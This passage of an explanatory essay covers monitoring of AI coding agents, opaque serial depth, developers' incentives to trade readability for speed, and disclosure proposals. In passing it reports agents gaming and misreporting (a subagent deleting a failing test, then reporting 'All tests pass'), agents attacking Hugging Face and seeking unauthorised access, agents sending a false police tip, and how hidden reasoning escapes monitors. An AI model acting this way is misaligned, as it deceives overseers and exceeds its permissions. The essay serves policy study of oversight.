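to read a single job. Random checks catch little if the fault is rare. Someone who reads 200 of the 4,000 steps has a 5% chance of seeing the one step in which a subagent deleted a failing test.

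Developers therefore use AI monitors and send people only what the monitors flag. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.5% of steps (an invented figure), it would produce 20 false alarms per job, which would take about ten minutes to read. This is manageable for one job but not for a thousand a day. OpenAI runs such monitoring on all use of Astra that involves tools, inside and outside the company, and acknowledges that this takes significant computing. That computing is also part of the legibility tax, because readable logs are of little use to a developer unless a person or a monitor reads them.

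A written plan makes this work easier by serving as an index. An engineer investigating the early vans can go straight to the database and planner subtasks and skip the booking page. But summaries from subagents can mislead, like any other explanation. A subagent that deletes the failing test can truthfully report "All tests pass", so the engineer still has to compare the summary with the record of commands.

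### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, propose a measure of how much a system could work out between one readable point and the next in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Their measure, *opaque serial depth*, is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that doesn't pass through anything people can interpret. Parallel work does not lengthen the chain. For example, a machine can sum eight numbers by adding four pairs at once, then adding the results in two pairs, then adding the last pair, which gives a depth of three even though it performs seven additions.

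By this count, the smallest Gemma 3 model has a depth of 4,490 and the largest 11,662. These are upper limits, because someone might find a shorter way to do the same computation. The count also uses smaller units than the estimate of 470 operations for Qwen3-235B in *13 Arguments*, so the two aren't comparable.

Redwood Research gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17),

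where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers the hidden state contains and *S* is the length of the text in tokens, with each logarithm rounded up. For an invented model with 60 layers, a hidden state of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 5,160.

| Invented system built on this model | Passes through the model between readable points | Opaque serial depth |
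|---|---|---|
| Any number of agents that reason and communicate in text | 1 | 5,160 |
| The same, with every layer run twice per token | 2 | 10,320 |
| One agent that takes 40 latent steps | 40 | 206,400 |
| Four such agents in a row, each starting from the last one's final internal state | 160 | 825,600 |

Among open models with a written chain of thought, Redwood Research found none above 17,000. Opaque memory can push the figure much higher, because an agent that reads stored internal states, reasons further and stores the result can extend the chain with every job. The van firm's agent could therefore base today's code on months of reasoning that nobody has read.

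A model's measured depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of text and revises it up to 48 times. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the drafts count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this decision to judgement. Redwood Research proposes a rule that counts a point in the computation as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, and developers have neither added new symbols without human meanings nor trained the model to use the output as a different kind of data.

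The rule lets a company calculate the depth before it trains a model, when changing the design is cheapest. But the depth doesn't reflect most of what happens in training, so it stays the same even if reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into gibberish. A single transfer of a KV cache may also add only slightly to the depth while passing on a lot of unreadable information. A low depth therefore limits how much hidden reasoning a system can do in sequence, but doesn't show that its logs are clear or complete.

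### Why a developer may not pay

A developer that gives up speed for readability bears the whole cost, but part of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose internal messages would make a coding agent worth 4% more to its customers. Readable messages would save the developer 2% in debugging and accidents, and save outsiders the equivalent of 5% in break-ins and faults (invented figures). By staying readable, the developer loses

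4% − 2% = 2%,

although everyone together gains

2% + 5% − 4% = 3%.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened. The agents had also sought unauthorised access to OpenAI's own systems, so the company had its own reasons to want a readable record.

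Competition worsens the trade-off. Every developer might prefer that all agents stay readable, but a developer that keeps its agents readable when others don't may lose customers to faster rivals. Kahn notes that businesses already complain about the price of the best models, and that studies have found looped transformers matching standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing. The SMELT study, which matched looped and ordinary models more closely, found a much smaller saving in training. If that smaller saving holds for the largest models, developers have less incentive to give up readability than they would if the saving were 50% to 90%.

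Firms have commercial reasons to keep text. Text lets them combine models from different suppliers, whereas passing caches usually ties sender and receiver to compatible versions, as Cheng and colleagues point out. Text also lets engineers repair a failed subtask without repeating the whole job. OpenAI uses its monitors' findings to improve its models' alignment. A customer such as the van firm may refuse to let an agent change its database unless someone can review the agent's plan.

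Companies have a reason to hide a model's reasoning, which is to protect the model from imitators. Kahn explains that obscuring the reasoning makes *distillation*, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's output, harder. But a developer can withhold a readable chain of thought from customers and still monitor it, so companies don't need an unreadable architecture to guard against distillation. Customers must then rely on the developer's own monitoring.

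### Disclosure and industry norms

If outsiders can't see how much readability a company has given up, they can't reward it for paying the tax. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published in September, asks companies for three things:

1. **Regular reports on architecture.** Companies would report the opaque serial depth of their models, and ideally whether agents exchange internal states or store them in shared memories. Outside evaluators would verify the reports.
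2. **Evidence on monitorability.** Companies would publish what they know about how it varies with architecture and training, perhaps every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run experiments of their own.
3. **A published policy.** Companies would explain which architectures concern them, what evidence would reassure them and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

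The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes, since a design is easier to drop before a company has built a product around it. Instead of reporting depth, or in addition to it, a company could report whether a new method improves a model's performance without written reasoning more than the model's overall improvement would predict. Ideally, companies would also disclose roughly what share of their research computing and staff goes to architectures that allow more hidden reasoning.

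In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, founded by several leading AI companies, published *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It recommends publishing monitorability tests and using the results when choosing algorithms, data and architectures. For example, a developer might reject a change that would slightly improve a model but make its chain of thought much harder to read. The brief also advises developers, "all else equal", to avoid training chains of thought to look nice and to prefer architectures that need written text for long reasoning, until interpretability tools offer similar insight. It does not recommend publishing chains of thought, since public scrutiny could push companies to tidy them up.

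The brief also states that other considerations may override its recommendations. For example, process supervision may make a system safer even if it makes the chain of thought less informative. MONA's approval is a related method, though it can apply to actions alone. The exception is reasonable, but recommendations that hold only "all else equal" give little guidance when an opaque design is much faster or more capable, and those are the cases that matter most.

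OpenAI has gone further in some respects. Besides committing not to train directly against its frontier models' reasoning, it describes preserving monitorability as a core research goal and monitors full records of Astra's internal use, including chains of thought. These commitments concern methods and aims and set no minimum level of monitorability. OpenAI released Astra after finding it less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that Astra was better aligned, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Fewer flags are good evidence of better behaviour only if the checks still detect misbehaviour as well as before.

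The legal writers O'Keefe and Winter argued in *Suspicious Minds* (November 2026) that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that capability must not advance at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise a system. They begin with the Hugging Face attack and several later disclosures, including one that Anthropic's agents had sent a false tip to a real police department. Someone investigating that tip would want to know whether the agents had misunderstood their task or meant to deceive, which the message alone could not show.

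Existing law does little to preserve such evidence. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A company whose agents communicate in internal states could report an incident on time yet still have no readable account of its cause.

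### Objections to depth limits and disclosure

Some researchers doubt that architecture is the right thing to restrict. Raschka notes that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model may also need fewer written steps. Pachocki expects monitorability to decline for reasons unrelated to architecture. If they are right, a limit on depth could rule out an efficient design without preventing most of the decline. This objection is strong against a rule based on depth alone, but weaker against Redwood Research's proposal, which also calls for direct evidence of monitorability.

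Others think a depth limit would be too lax to help. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post by the writer of *13 Arguments*, quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who asked specialists in circuit complexity about such arguments. They agreed that a limit achieves little unless it is very low, and Irving calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". The post also gives a rough estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks twice as long without written reasoning. If that relationship held, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long, so even a "factor of two" could matter. The writer has limited confidence in the estimate and expects repeated layers to have a smaller effect than new ones.

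How much developers would lose under a depth limit is just as uncertain. According to the post, loop counts in published models have fallen as the models have grown, from an average of 32 in a model with 3.5 billion parameters to two in one with 20 billion. If a few loops are also best for the largest models, developers would lose almost nothing under a generous limit. The limit would matter only if someone found a way to benefit from hundreds of loops.

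Judging systems by a single number can also penalise the wrong design. Redwood Research's method gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because the model performs long sequences of very small calculations. Redwood considers this a flaw in its definition of depth. If a regulator set a legal limit on depth, companies would have a reason to redesign harmless parts of a model while leaving unreadable messages between agents in place.

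Companies may also object that disclosure reveals trade secrets. Redwood Research accepts that its proposal would share some intellectual property, but suggests reporting a model's depth as a multiple of a known open model's. Evaluators might not need to see the architecture if they could interview employees and receive reports from whistleblowers. This protects secrets but makes evaluators rely on what employees know and are willing to disclose.

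No disclosure rule removes a rival's incentive to go further. Daniel Kokotajlo made this point to Pachocki after the Astra reports, when he urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with careful technical specifications. To protect a company that keeps its agents readable, the standard would also have to cover competitors that had not signed up voluntarily, and evaluators would have to be able to tell when a competitor was running a deeper model than it had reported.
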